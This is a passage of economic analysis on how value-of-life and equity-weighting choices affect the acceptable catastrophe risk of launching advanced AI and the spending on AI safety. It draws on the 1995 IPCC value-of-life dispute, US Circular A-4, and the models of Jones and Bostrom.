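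Interest rates and other market data cannot show how much more well-being a dollar brings in Nigeria than in America, because no one chooses between having it as a Nigerian and having it as an American. With a ū of 42, a year of life in the poorer region has a utility of 36, six times the American figure. Dividing that region's whole utility function by 6 makes a year of life count equally in both places. Dividing it by 36 instead makes a dollar count equally, but makes a year of life in the poorer region worth one-sixth of an American one.

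All three versions predict the same choices within each region. They also give the same verdict for the world if both regions break even at the same risk, which happens at ε = 1 with equal proportional benefits. At ε = 1.5, the regions break even at different risks, and the verdict for the world depends on the version used.

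## What does equity weighting change?

Adding up gains and losses across regions requires deciding how much a poor person's money and life should count. With income-scaled values, a dollar counts the same whoever has it, so a life counts for less where people have less money to spend on safety. Equity weights are multipliers that make a dollar of benefit count for more when it goes to a poorer person. Economists introduced them to climate change research after a 1995 dispute over how to value deaths in poor countries.

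### The dispute over the 1995 climate report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, was then preparing its second major report. One chapter estimated the damage from global warming, including deaths. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that the chapter valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones. The chapter based these values on what people in each place were willing and able to pay to avoid a risk of death.

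At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries refused to accept a summary of the chapter. They wanted a single value for every life, preferably the higher one. The economists would not change the chapter, and IPCC rules required the summary to match it, so the meeting ended in deadlock. According to the Indian magazine Down To Earth, the objecting governments said the work "contained errors".

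India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had already written to other ministers in March, calling the method "absurd and discriminatory". The Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, reprinted his letter in its *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1995). Nath rejected the idea that the value of a life should be proportional to the victim's income. He added that developing countries had not caused the warming, and that using market exchange rates understated the damage they would suffer.

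David Pearce, a London economist who helped write the chapter, said there was no scientific basis for valuing every life at the rich-country level. A common value might be legitimate, he said, but the IPCC had not asked for one, and averaging the values would not change the main conclusions much. The case for scaling values to income is that they then reflect people's own trade-offs. A government that bought safety for poor villagers at the rich-country price would spend money that the villagers would rather have for food or schooling.

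Critics replied that the values ranked lives by wealth. The Independent found an admission in the IPCC's own documents that the figures "reflect discrimination against the less well off". Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute also thought the values favoured inaction. He said that, by the chapter's figures, a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause damage worth 1.5% to 2% of world output, while preventing it would cost more than 2%. David Pearce denied that his work was an argument for doing nothing.

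Meyer also objected that the chapter valued lives in poor countries as if incomes there would stay low, while other IPCC work assumed they would rise. This objection applies to growth-risk models too. If AI made a poor region ten times richer, an income elasticity (ε) of 1 would make the value of a life there ten times higher.

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* eventually stated that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. It also stated that valuing every life at the global average could leave total damage unchanged and raise poor countries' share of it, while valuing every life at the rich-country figure would raise the total several times over.

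In the climate dispute, valuing poor people's lives more highly strengthened the case for action, because the deaths were part of the damage and the cost of preventing them was money. AI could both save and end lives in poor countries, so valuing those lives more highly has a less straightforward effect on a growth-risk model.

### How weights make lives equal

The equity weight for a person with income y_i is

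w_i = (y_ref / y_i)^η

where y_ref is a reference income and η sets the strength of the weighting. Someone with the reference income has a weight of 1. If the reference is $60,000, a person with $10,000 has a weight of 6 at η = 1 and 14.7 at η = 1.5.

One reason for such weights is that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. On that reasoning alone, η would equal γ, the curvature of utility. But some people think that inequality is bad in itself, which would justify a higher η. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007) point out in *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change* that η need not equal γ. Analysts could try to infer η from a country's taxes or foreign aid, but they would then copy any unfairness in those policies.

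Multiplying the weight by the income-scaled value of a life gives

w_i × V_i = V_US × (y_i / y_US)^ε × (y_ref / y_i)^η

When η = ε, the person's own income, y_i, cancels out, and every life has the value

V_US × (y_ref / y_US)^ε

This is the VSL of someone with the reference income, so the choice of reference income determines whether the common value is the US one or a lower one. In the earlier two-region example, 1 billion people have incomes of $60,000 and a VSL of $7.2 million, and 7 billion have incomes of $10,000. When ε and η are both 1, every life is worth $7.2 million if the reference is the richer region's income, $1.95 million if it is the world average of $16,250, and $1.2 million if it is the poorer region's income.

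If η is lower than ε, poor people's lives still count for less after weighting. At ε = 1.5 and η = 1, a life has a weighted value of $2.9 million in the poorer region and $7.2 million in the richer one. At ε = 1 and η = 1.5, a life in the poorer region has a weighted value of $17.6 million, more than twice that of a life in the richer region.

After 1995, the IPCC moved towards equal values. *The Use of Average Damages*, part of the IPCC's 2001 report, describes applying an average VSL to all countries and cites an estimate of about 1 million euros for the world. It calls this value "equity adjusted" and, citing *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages* (Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, 1997), says that it implies weights with an elasticity of 1. By the formula above, that is true if ε is also 1. The 1997 paper addresses the criticism that different values for the same reduction in risk are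 unethical. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes the 2001 approach as a recommendation, meant to treat all human beings as equal.

### Why a person's own trade-off does not change

An equity weight applies to a person's dollars whether they are spent on safety or on anything else, so a consistent analyst uses the same weight for all of that person's costs and benefits. Anthoff and colleagues require this of any cost-benefit analysis that uses equity weights. If a woman in the poorer region has a weight of 6, the analyst multiplies both her extra income and her VSL by 6, so her v and the risk she would accept stay the same.

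In the two-region example, with ε = 1, η = 1 and the richer region's income as the reference, the totals in trillions of dollars are:

| | Richer region | Poorer region, unweighted | Poorer region, weighted | World, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption gain | 60 | 70 | 420 | 480 |
| Value of averted deaths | 144 | 168 | 1,008 | 1,152 |
| Value of all lives at risk | 7,200 | 8,400 | 50,400 | 57,600 |

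With equity weights, the break-even risk is (480 + 1,152) / 57,600, or 2.83%, the same as without them. People in each region break even at 2.83% by their own trade-offs, so giving one region's trade-offs more weight doesn't change the result.

At ε = 1.5, the poorer region accepts more risk than the richer one, and the world's unweighted break-even risk is 3.22%. Weights with η = 1 raise the poorer region's share of the total value of lives from 32% to 74% and the break-even risk to 3.73%. With η = 1.5, every life counts equally, and the break-even risk is 3.89%, the average of everyone's own break-even risk. An AI with a 3.5% risk would be above the break-even level without weights but below it with either set of weights.

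Changing the reference income has no effect on any of these results, because it multiplies every gain and loss by the same number. It can still change the dollar figures. In *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, Anthoff and colleagues calculated the damage from an extra tonne of carbon emissions with a model of 16 world regions, and their estimates differ by two orders of magnitude depending on the reference region. Yet the same policies pass a cost-benefit test whichever region is the reference, as long as the analyst weights costs and benefits in the same way.

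Equity weights matter most when the winners and losers have different incomes. In one of Anthoff and colleagues' scenarios, with future well-being discounted at 3% a year, an extra tonne of carbon brings a small net benefit without weights but does net damage with them, largely because harm in sub-Saharan Africa gets a very high weight. The two-region example doesn't have separate groups of winners and losers, since everyone faces the same catastrophe and gains in proportion to income.

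It also ignores inequality within each region. Anthoff and colleagues found that using national instead of regional incomes could more than double their estimates.

### Weights and very large gains

A weight based on today's income is accurate only for small changes. With log utility, a woman with $10,000 gets six times as much well-being from her next dollar as someone with $60,000. If AI raised her income to $60,000, another dollar would add no more to her well-being than it adds to the richer person's today, so applying a weight of 6 to her whole gain would overstate the benefit. Anthoff and colleagues give a similar warning about large changes in climate policy. Jones's model avoids the problem by adding up well-being instead of weighted dollars.

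Adding up well-being doesn't necessarily count everyone's life equally. In Jones's formula, a year of life at one-sixth of US consumption has a utility of 4.2 with log utility and 1 with γ = 2, compared with 6 for the average American. Equity weights with η = γ reproduce these numbers exactly. The weights correct for a dollar being worth more to a poor person, but the formula also treats a year of life with little consumption as a worse year. To count the years equally, an analyst has to reject that judgment or give each region its own constant, ū.

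### Weighting lives but not dollars

Some analysts may want to value every life equally but leave consumption gains in ordinary dollars. In the two-region example, doing this with the richer region's VSL gave a break-even risk of 2.23%.

Serious reasons support this choice. Nath argued that harm to people must count equally wherever they live, and someone can believe that without believing that a dollar should count for more in India than in America. The IPCC summary likewise observes that life is outside the market and that societies may want to preserve it equally. EPA already does something similar within the US, combining its single VSL with other gains and losses that it normally leaves unweighted.

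Another argument is that governments can redistribute money afterwards, while nobody can compensate the dead. An analyst could then count dollars equally and leave inequality to taxes and aid. But according to the IPCC summary, separating efficiency from fairness in this way is valid only if institutions for redistribution exist or can be created. They usually exist within a country, but no international institution could share out the gains from AI on anything like the scale needed.

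The main argument against weighting only lives is that it can reject a risk that everyone affected would accept. At ε = 1, all 8 billion people in the example would accept a risk of up to 2.83% by their own trade-offs, but an analyst who weights only lives would reject an AI with a risk of 2.5%. This happens because this valuation gives people in the poorer region an implausible v of 18.

The reference income also starts to affect the verdict:

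| Common value for every life, ε = 1 | Break-even risk with unweighted dollars | Break-even risk with weighted dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $7.2 million (richer region) | 2.23% | 2.83% |
| $1.95 million (world average) | 2.83% | 2.83% |
| $1.2 million (poorer region) | 3.35% | 2.83% |

An analyst who used the lowest value of a life would approve a 3% risk that everyone would refuse. The world average gives the right answer here only because it leaves the total value of lives unchanged, which the IPCC noted could happen.

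When the same people bear the risk and receive the income gains, weighting both is easier to defend than weighting only the risk. A defender of weighting only the risk might answer that people's own trade-offs are the wrong guide when a company imposes the risk without asking them. That may justify a stricter limit on risk for everyone, Americans included, but it gives no reason to count income gains for less, relative to survival, when they go to poor people.

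The opposite mistake is to weight twice. Anthoff and colleagues cite the economist James Mirrlees's warning that estimated prices may already reflect the distribution of income and so conflict with weights. If an analyst gave everyone a VSL of $7.2 million and then multiplied all gains and losses in the poorer region by 6, a life there would count as $43.2 million, and the break-even risk would drop to 2.16%.

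### What governments and donors do

US agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to cost-benefit analysis. A revision in November 2023 allowed them to weight benefits and costs by income. It set η at 1.4 and used the US median income as the reference, so a dollar counted about 2.6 times as much for a group with half that income. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version, which calls for a description of who gains and who loses but sets no weights.

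US practice on deaths abroad has been closer to the method that delegates rejected in Geneva. EPA's 2023 estimates of climate damage scale the US VSL to each country's income with ε = 1, and the main estimates use no equity weights. During Trump's first term, the government's main estimates counted only damage within the United States, so they gave foreign deaths no value. In January 2025, Trump withdrew the estimates that federal agencies shared and told EPA to consider abandoning the calculation.

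A national government may have reasons to reject the usual global weights even if it cares about foreigners. *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change* (2008) objects that those weights do not value a country's own harm at domestic values. In the two-region example, using world-average income as the reference would reduce the value of a life in the richer region from $7.2 million to $1.95 million. The paper proposes four alternatives, called sovereignty, altruism, good neighbour and compensation, which differ in how much a country cares about foreigners and how liable it is for harming them. Anthoff and colleagues instead suggest using the income of the country doing the analysis as the reference, which values harm to others as if it fell on that country's own people.

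In a framework published in 2021, Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, values a year of healthy life at $100,000 for anyone in the world but gives a dollar more weight when it goes to a poorer person. The framework measures benefits in dollars to someone with an income of $50,000 and assumes log utility, so a dollar counts 100 times as much for someone who lives on $500 a year. A healthy year is therefore worth $1,000 of the poorer person's own money, which is two years' income for them, just as $100,000 is for the richer person.

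If income equals consumption, this implies a v of about 2 everywhere, a third of Jones's figure. The grantmaker designed the framework to compare grants, not to judge extinction risks, but the lower v would matter in Jones's model. With log utility, 10% growth and no mortality benefit, the break-even risk is 57% at v = 2 and 36% at v = 6. This gap comes entirely from the framework's lower value of health relative to income, not from its equal treatment of rich and poor.

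### Does priority for the worse off favour earlier AI?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom reaches a related conclusion without using money. He argues that prioritarianism, the view that the same benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off, would favour launching superintelligence sooner. In his example, a rich man has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. A hundred dollars might help him as much as it would help a poor man, but a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor man.

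Bostrom's first reason is that poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain from a successful launch, because their present lives are harder. The larger gain assumes that AI would bring everyone to a similar standard of living. If AI raised all incomes by the same percentage and ε were 1, giving poor people priority would not change the answer. Someone who refuses to value a year of a poor person's life less than a year of a rich person's could also reject the claim that the poor have less to lose.

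The second reason is that old and ill people are more likely to die before a safer launch. Suppose launching now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and waiting ten years would cut that risk to 5%. If society launches now, everyone has a 90% chance of living to see a successful launch. If it waits, that chance is 94% for a young woman with a 1% chance of dying in those ten years, but only 38% for an old woman with a 60% chance of dying. In a population with 19 young people for every old one, the average chance with waiting is 91%, so waiting is slightly better. If old people's chances count double, the weighted average falls to 89%, and launching now is better.

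Bostrom thinks the link between poverty and early death strengthens the case for developing AI quickly, since people in poor countries have fewer years left to live despite being younger on average.

The argument becomes less clear when length of life helps decide who is worse off. If people with few years left are worse off, old people get extra weight and the best launch date moves earlier, but if people who have lived fewer years so far are worse off, young people get it and the date moves later. Bostrom rejects the second view with a case in which two patients, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30 without a drug, and the only dose would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim.

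Bostrom prefers to consider total lifespan. In rich countries, he expects people now around 80 to have the shortest lifespans, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer than most people will. Far more people are well under 80 than well over it, so this view gives less weight to the young and again favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern, and Bostrom leaves the effect there open.

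The view most favourable to waiting is that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. Young people would then have a strong claim to reach 70, and an early launch would put that at risk. Old people would lose little by waiting, and centuries of extra life would be worth much less to everyone. Bostrom accepts that, on this view, the best launch date would be significantly later. But he rejects the view, arguing that extra years seem unappealing today because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

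People also care about one another. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. But giving old people's wishes extra weight also gives extra weight to their concern for the young, which would push the best date slightly later.

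## What if AI saves some people and the catastrophe would kill everyone?

Old and young people would die in the same catastrophe but stand to gain different amounts from an early launch. The same may be true of rich and poor countries. Jones rules out such differences by assumption, since the people in his model "each benefit" from AI and "each suffer the loss" if the world ends. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but leaves the question outside the paper's scope.

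If AI's medical benefits go mainly to one group, the value placed on a life no longer cancels out, even if AI doesn't raise consumption. The distributions used here are assumptions chosen to show how much the answer can change, not forecasts of who will get the cures.

### One region saved, both at risk

The two regions are the same as before: the richer one has 1 billion people, each with a VSL of $7.2 million, and the poorer one has 7 billion people with one-sixth of the income. AI now averts deaths equal to 2% of one region's population and does nothing for the other. Nobody's consumption changes, and a catastrophe would still kill all 8 billion people.

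If only the richer region benefits, AI averts 20 million deaths. With equal values, the break-even risk is 20 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.25%. At ε = 1, the averted deaths are worth $144 trillion and the lives at risk $15,600 trillion, which gives 0.92%. (These figures again ignore the small chance that a catastrophe prevents the benefits.)

| Value of a life in the poorer region | Richer region's share of the total value of lives | Break-even risk if only the richer region benefits | Break-even risk if only the poorer region benefits |
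|---|---|---|---|
| $7.2 million (equal values) | 12.5% | 0.25% | 1.75% |
| $1.2 million (ε = 1) | 46% | 0.92% | 1.08% |
| $490,000 (ε = 1.5) | 68% | 1.35% | 0.65% |

Income scaling raises the break-even risk when the rich benefit and lowers it when the poor do. When the rich benefit, the averted deaths are worth $144 trillion under every valuation, because scaling doesn't change rich people's VSLs. But at ε = 1, scaling reduces the value of the lives a catastrophe would end from $57,600 trillion to $15,600 trillion, so the same benefit justifies more risk.

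When the poor benefit, scaling shrinks both the benefit and the loss, but it shrinks the benefit more. At ε = 1, the value of the averted deaths falls by five-sixths, from $1,008 trillion to $168 trillion. The total value at risk falls by less than three-quarters, because it includes a billion rich people whose lives are still valued in full.

Each break-even risk is 2% multiplied by the benefiting region's share of the total value of lives. The two shares always add up to 100%, so the break-even risk was 2% under every valuation when AI saved the same proportion of people in both regions.

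Moving from equal values to ε = 1 makes a 0.5% risk acceptable if only the richer region benefits, and makes a 1.5% risk unacceptable if only the poorer region benefits. Equity weights with η = ε changed nothing at ε = 1 when everyone gained in proportion, but when only the richer region benefits, they lower the acceptable risk from 0.92% back to 0.25%.

The value placed on lives in each region matters less when the poorer region shares some of the benefits. If AI averts deaths equal to 2% of the richer region's population and 1% of the poorer region's, the break-even risk is 1.13% with equal values, 1.46% at ε = 1 and 1.68% at ε = 1.5. The highest figure is about 1.5 times the lowest, compared with more than five times when all the benefits go to the richer region.

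### What happens to the 25%

In Jones's model, halving mortality everywhere justified a risk of 25% without any growth. Averting the deaths of 2% of people is a small benefit by comparison.

Without AI, each person can expect 50 discounted years of life. Suppose AI raises this to 66.7 in the richer region and leaves it at 50 in the poorer one. If a year of life has the same value in both regions, the world average rises only to 52.1, because seven people in eight gain nothing. The break-even risk is then 1 − 50/52.1, or 4%. Income scaling gives the richer region's years more weight in the average, so the break-even risk rises to 13% at ε = 1 and 18% at ε = 1.5.

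If mortality halves only in the poorer region, the break-even risk is 23% with equal values, 15% at ε = 1 and 10% at ε = 1.5.

The 25% floor therefore holds only if everyone gets the cures. Someone who counts every life equally but expects the cures to stay in rich countries should start from a floor closer to 4% and add whatever growth is worth.

### How much a foreign life is worth, and whether it counts

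A government might count only its own citizens. If only the richer region benefits, its government compares 20 million citizens saved with a billion at risk, and accepts a risk of up to 2%. That is eight times the risk it would accept if it valued every life in the world equally. The multiple equals the world's population divided by the region's, so it would be about 24 for the United States, which has about 340 million people.

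Using a global value of a life instead of a US one would not change this 2%. The government's answer differs from the world's because the government leaves 7 billion people out of its calculation.

One formula covers both choices. If the richer region's government counts a foreign life as a fraction f of a domestic one,

break-even risk = 2% / (1 + 7f)

The acceptable risk is 0.25% with f = 1, 0.92% with f = 1/6 (income scaling at ε = 1), and 2% with f = 0. Even a low f makes a large difference because foreigners greatly outnumber citizens. Counting each foreigner as a seventh of a citizen halves the acceptable risk from 2% to 1%.

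But the reasons for choosing f differ. Income scaling bases f on what poor people would pay for their own safety, and the same reasoning would apply to poor citizens at home. A national count sets f to zero for every foreigner, however rich. *Ethical Choices Inside Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis* lists these as separate ethical decisions, one about whose harms to include and the other about whether to value risks to rich and poor people differently.

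Counting only a country's own citizens can also lead to more caution. If only the poorer region benefits, the richer region's citizens face the risk without any gain, so their government accepts no risk, while valuing all lives equally across the world gives an acceptable risk of 1.75%. If both regions benefit in the same proportion, the acceptable risk is 2% for both the national and global counts.

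US regulators have traditionally assigned the same value to every life at home and no value to lives abroad. Rowell (2015), in *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change*, calls the use of a global figure for carbon damage a startling departure from the practice of excluding foreign impacts entirely. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, now back in force, agencies are to consider domestic rather than global effects, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*.

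The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 had let agencies count effects on noncitizens abroad in some cases, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains. The revision recommended that agencies doing a global analysis add a separate one for US citizens and residents. A peer reviewer in *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis* wanted the analysis of effects on citizens and residents to be the primary one instead.

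President Trump's 2025 order on energy (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, 2025) requires agencies that evaluate global effects to report them separately from domestic ones. Agencies can still give those effects a value above zero. In the two-region example, a government that followed this rule would report its own break-even risk of 2% and, separately, the expected deaths abroad.

### Values between zero and equality

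Rowell and Wexler (2014), in *Valuing Foreign Lives*, suggest valuing a foreign life at what people at home would pay to protect it. For Americans, that amount is probably not zero, since internet surveys about losses from climate change in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* strongly suggest that US residents place some value on foreign lives.

This method suits an aid budget better than a decision to launch AI, because it measures how generous people are towards strangers, while a launch puts those strangers in danger. Someone who would pay very little to rescue a family abroad can still think it wrong to kill that family for her own benefit.

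A government that cared about everyone equally might have reasons to act as if it did not. Masur (2015), in *The Intractable Normative Complexities of Valuing Foreign Lives*, argues that the best value to place on foreign lives in climate policy is whichever one persuades other countries to cut their emissions. If the United States acted as if Chinese and Indian lives were worth nothing, China and India might conclude that they had to sign a treaty to protect their people. But valuing those lives equally might work better, because it would show good faith.

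Masur's argument relies on the fact that no country can do much about the climate alone. In the two-region example, one region's launch determines the outcome for everyone, so its government doesn't need the other's cooperation. The argument would apply if several countries could build the AI and safety depended on an agreement among them.

### The loss to the other region

Suppose the richer region launches AI at a catastrophe risk of δ and only its own people benefit. Its expected gain is (2% − δ) × 1 billion lives. The poorer region's expected loss is δ × 7 billion lives.

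| Risk of catastrophe | Expected lives gained, richer region | Expected lives lost, poorer region | Net result for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 17.5 million | 17.5 million | 0 |
| 0.5% | 15 million | 35 million | 20 million lost |
| 1% | 10 million | 70 million | 60 million lost |
| 2% | 0 | 140 million | 140 million lost |

At its own limit of 2%, the richer region gains nothing on balance, and the poorer region loses an expected 140 million lives, valued at $168 trillion when ε = 1.

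Income-scaled values are useful for the narrower question of whether the winners could pay the losers enough to accept the risk. At a 0.5% risk and ε = 1, each person in the poorer region would need about $6,000, or $42 trillion in total. The richer region's net gain is worth $108 trillion to its people, so they could pay that compensation, at $42,000 each, and still be better off. Above a 0.92% risk, they could no longer afford it.

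If the richer region pays the poorer one, both can prefer the launch, and an analyst who counts lives equally has much less to object to. If it doesn't pay, the poorer region bears an expected loss of 35 million lives, and its people gain nothing from the fact that they could have been compensated. The 0.92% limit is therefore reasonable only if the launch comes with a payment. The payment would also have to come before the launch, because a catastrophe would kill everyone in both regions.

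### Would poorer people consent?

People who get neither medicine nor money from AI have no self-interested reason to accept any risk. But the poorer region might gain from growth, and its people may value that growth more, relative to their own survival, than rich people do.

Suppose they get no medicine, and the richer region launches AI at a 2% risk of death. At ε = 1, that risk is worth $24,000 to someone with an income of $10,000, so a single payment of one year's income would not be enough. At ε = 1.5, it is worth $9,800, and the payment would just cover it.

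Lasting growth could be worth far more. Suppose someone with the example's v of 3 would see her consumption stay flat without a launch, but rise sixfold for the rest of her life, to today's level in the richer region, if a launch succeeded. Under Jones's utility function, her break-even risk is 22% for γ = 2 and 14% for γ = 3. She would then find a 2% risk well worth taking, even with no medical benefit.

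A poorer region might refuse a launch that a richer one wants, or the reverse. Chevalier (2025) raises the second possibility in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's spending paper. She warns that if the United States put costly limits on AI development, countries that gain more from immediate economic benefits might act in ways that increase the risk.

People can have an expected gain from a risk without having consented to it. Bostrom cautions that people's stated preferences may differ from what these calculations say is in their interest, partly because groups disagree about how risky AI is and how good life would be afterwards. Poorer people would also have to trust that the growth would reach them, because they would bear the risk at launch and the richer region would decide later how much to share. A woman who would accept a 2% risk for a sixfold rise in consumption could reasonably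 refuse if that rise were only promised.

### Different prices on the two sides

If AI's benefits are unequal, the average value of the lives saved can legitimately differ from the average value of the lives at risk. But an analyst can also create this difference by accident, by taking the medical benefits from a US study and the cost of the catastrophe from a global one.

Suppose an analyst values each averted death at $10 million, a US value of a statistical life (VSL), and each death in the catastrophe at $2 million, a global average. AI averts 160 million deaths, spread evenly over a world of 8 billion people. The averted deaths are then valued at $1,600 trillion and the lives at risk at $16,000 trillion, so the break-even risk appears to be 10%. Using either value for both would give 2%, because the mixed values inflate the mortality benefit fivefold relative to the loss.

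With Jones's larger benefit, the same mistake turns 25% into 62.5%, because it applies the US value of life to the years AI adds and the global value to the years people would have had anyway. Jones avoids this by using one value throughout. Swapping the two values would cause the opposite error and divide the benefit by five.

The analyst might reply that AI will save only Americans, whose lives have a VSL of $10 million. She could then defend using two values of a life, provided she also defends income scaling, but she could no longer count 160 million averted deaths. Two percent of Americans is 6.8 million people, whose lives are worth $68 trillion at $10 million each. The break-even risk is then 0.43% instead of 10%.

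## How do US and global values change what should be spent on reducing the risk?

The analyst who mixed a US and a global value was comparing lives with lives, so using a single value on both sides would have corrected her mistake. A government that is deciding how much to spend on AI safety has no such remedy. It pays in money and gains in lives, so the value of a life appears only once and nothing cancels it. Spending is worthwhile if

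fall in risk × number of people × V > cost

Suppose a programme lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by 0.1 percentage points. Among 340 million Americans, that averts 340,000 expected deaths. Averting them is worth $3.4 trillion at the US value of $10 million per life, but only $0.9 trillion at the OECD's global average of $2.7 million. If the programme costs $2 trillion, it is worth funding at the US value but not at the global one. But if the government also counts the other 7.7 billion people, the benefits far exceed the cost at either value.

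### What removing a 1% risk is worth

Jones's figure of $100,000 per person for removing a 1% risk, at $10 million per life, is more than a year of US output per head. The money protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so he spreads the spending over time. He suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years. His benchmark is Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

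The $100,000 is too high as a single payment, because people get poorer as they pay. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, calculates the effect for a person with $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million. With an elasticity of 1, she would pay $990 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, close to the $1,000 given by multiplying the risk by the VSL. She would pay a little over $9,000 instead of $10,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 1,000, and about $48,000 instead of $100,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 100.

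Hammitt doubts that people would pay even $48,000. American households with about that income spend $54,000 a year, a third of it on housing, and it is hard to see how they could live on what was left after the payment. Raising the elasticity to 3 only lowers the payment to about $31,000. He takes this as a sign that the standard model itself overstates what people would pay to remove large risks.

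For people in poor countries, the size of the error depends on which value of a life the analyst uses. At ε = 1, someone with $10,000 has a VSL of $1.7 million, and by the same formula she would give up 81% of her money to remove a 1% risk, the same share as the American. Multiplying the 1% risk by the US value gives $100,000, ten times everything she has.

A similar correction appears in an earlier paper that Jones wrote with two colleagues. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, asked how much of one year's consumption Americans would give up to avoid the pandemic's deaths. They assumed that the disease would kill 0.81% of people, that each victim would lose 14.5 years, and that a year of life was worth six years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 70.5%. With γ = 2, the answer falls to 41.3%. If a is the answer from multiplication, the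 corrected share is

1 − 1 / (1 + a)

For Jones's 1% risk, a is $100,000 divided by yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 1.8. The corrected payment is 64% of a year's consumption, or $36,000. If people pay over ten years instead, a is only 0.18 in each year, and the corrected payments add up to about $85,000. Spreading the payments therefore closes most of the gap between the corrected amount and $100,000, provided there is enough time before the danger arrives.

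### How Jones gets from a risk to a share of GDP

How much to spend on safety depends on both what safety is worth and how much of it money can buy, which may not be much. In Jones's model, people choose how much of their income to spend on safety over about ten years, after which they either all die or all survive. His main results give no weight to future generations.

Suppose people already spend x each. Spending 1% more costs them 1% of x. If it lowers the risk, δ, by η percent of itself, the gain is η percent of δ × V. At the best level of spending the cost and the gain are equal, so x = η × δ × V. Dividing by a year's consumption, c, gives

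x / c = η × δ × (V / c)

Jones uses cautious round numbers. He assumes that spending 1% more lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, that the risk is 1%, and that a life is worth 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

His full model replaces the fixed η with a curve along which each extra dollar buys less safety:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−ax)

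δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and a measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He also lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million, because the average American would have 30 years left to live instead of 40 when the danger came.

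These inputs produce the spending of 15.8% of GDP a year mentioned earlier, which leaves a risk of 0.67% after ten years. Halving either the risk or the value of a life lowers the share to 8.3%, because the model multiplies the two. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the share would be 5.9%. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises the original share to 29.5%.

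In Jones's simulations, which also vary the initial risk between 0% and 2%, the best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. The best share was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, and it was zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's summary that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

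These shares look too high for the assumptions behind them, because the equation in the March 2025 version appears to compare ten years of risk reduction with one year of cost. This problem doesn't depend on the value of a life. In the baseline, an American gives up 15.8% of her consumption for ten years, about $88,000 in all, to lower her risk of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $7.5 million per life. When all ten years of cost are counted, the baseline justifies no spending, because even the first dollar reduces risk by an amount worth only about 42 cents.

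With the same correction, the right share to spend is 15.8% for a risk of 10% and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. Those two risks are the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, so very large budgets still make sense for anyone who accepts the survey. At a risk of 1%, they make sense only if safety spending works better than he assumes. It may well, because his baseline assumes that spending a full year of US output would remove only a quarter of the risk.

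### The same model in a poorer country

Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending. Chevalier suggests that the natural extension is for each government to spend in proportion to its GDP. That is right if ε is 1, because V/c is then 180 everywhere. The amount in dollars would still depend on income. If the right share is 2% of income, it is $1,200 a year for someone with an income of $60,000 and $200 for someone with $10,000.

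The share also changes at other elasticities. The next table compares the United States with a country with one-sixth of the US income per person and six times the population. The two economies are therefore the same size, and a given share of GDP buys the same amount of safety in each. The last column is recalculated from Jones's equation for a risk of 10%, counting the full cost and assuming each country acts alone.

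| Valuation | Value of a life in years of consumption | Share relative to the US, simple calculation | Share of GDP, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 180 | 100% | 15.8% |
| Poorer country, ε = 0.8 | 258 | 143% | 19.7% |
| Poorer country, ε = 1 | 180 | 100% | 15.8% |
| Poorer country, ε = 1.5 | 73 | 41% | 6.1% |
| Poorer country, US value of $10 million | 1,080 | 600% | 34.5% |

The 41% is (1/6)^0.5, the poorer country's ratio of VSL to income as a fraction of the US ratio when ε is 1.5. In the full model, the poorer country's spending share is slightly lower, at 38% of the US share, because no spending is worthwhile unless the benefit of the first dollars exceeds a threshold. At ε = 1.5, a country with less than about one-eighteenth of US income per person would not reach the threshold, even if its economy were as large as that of the US.

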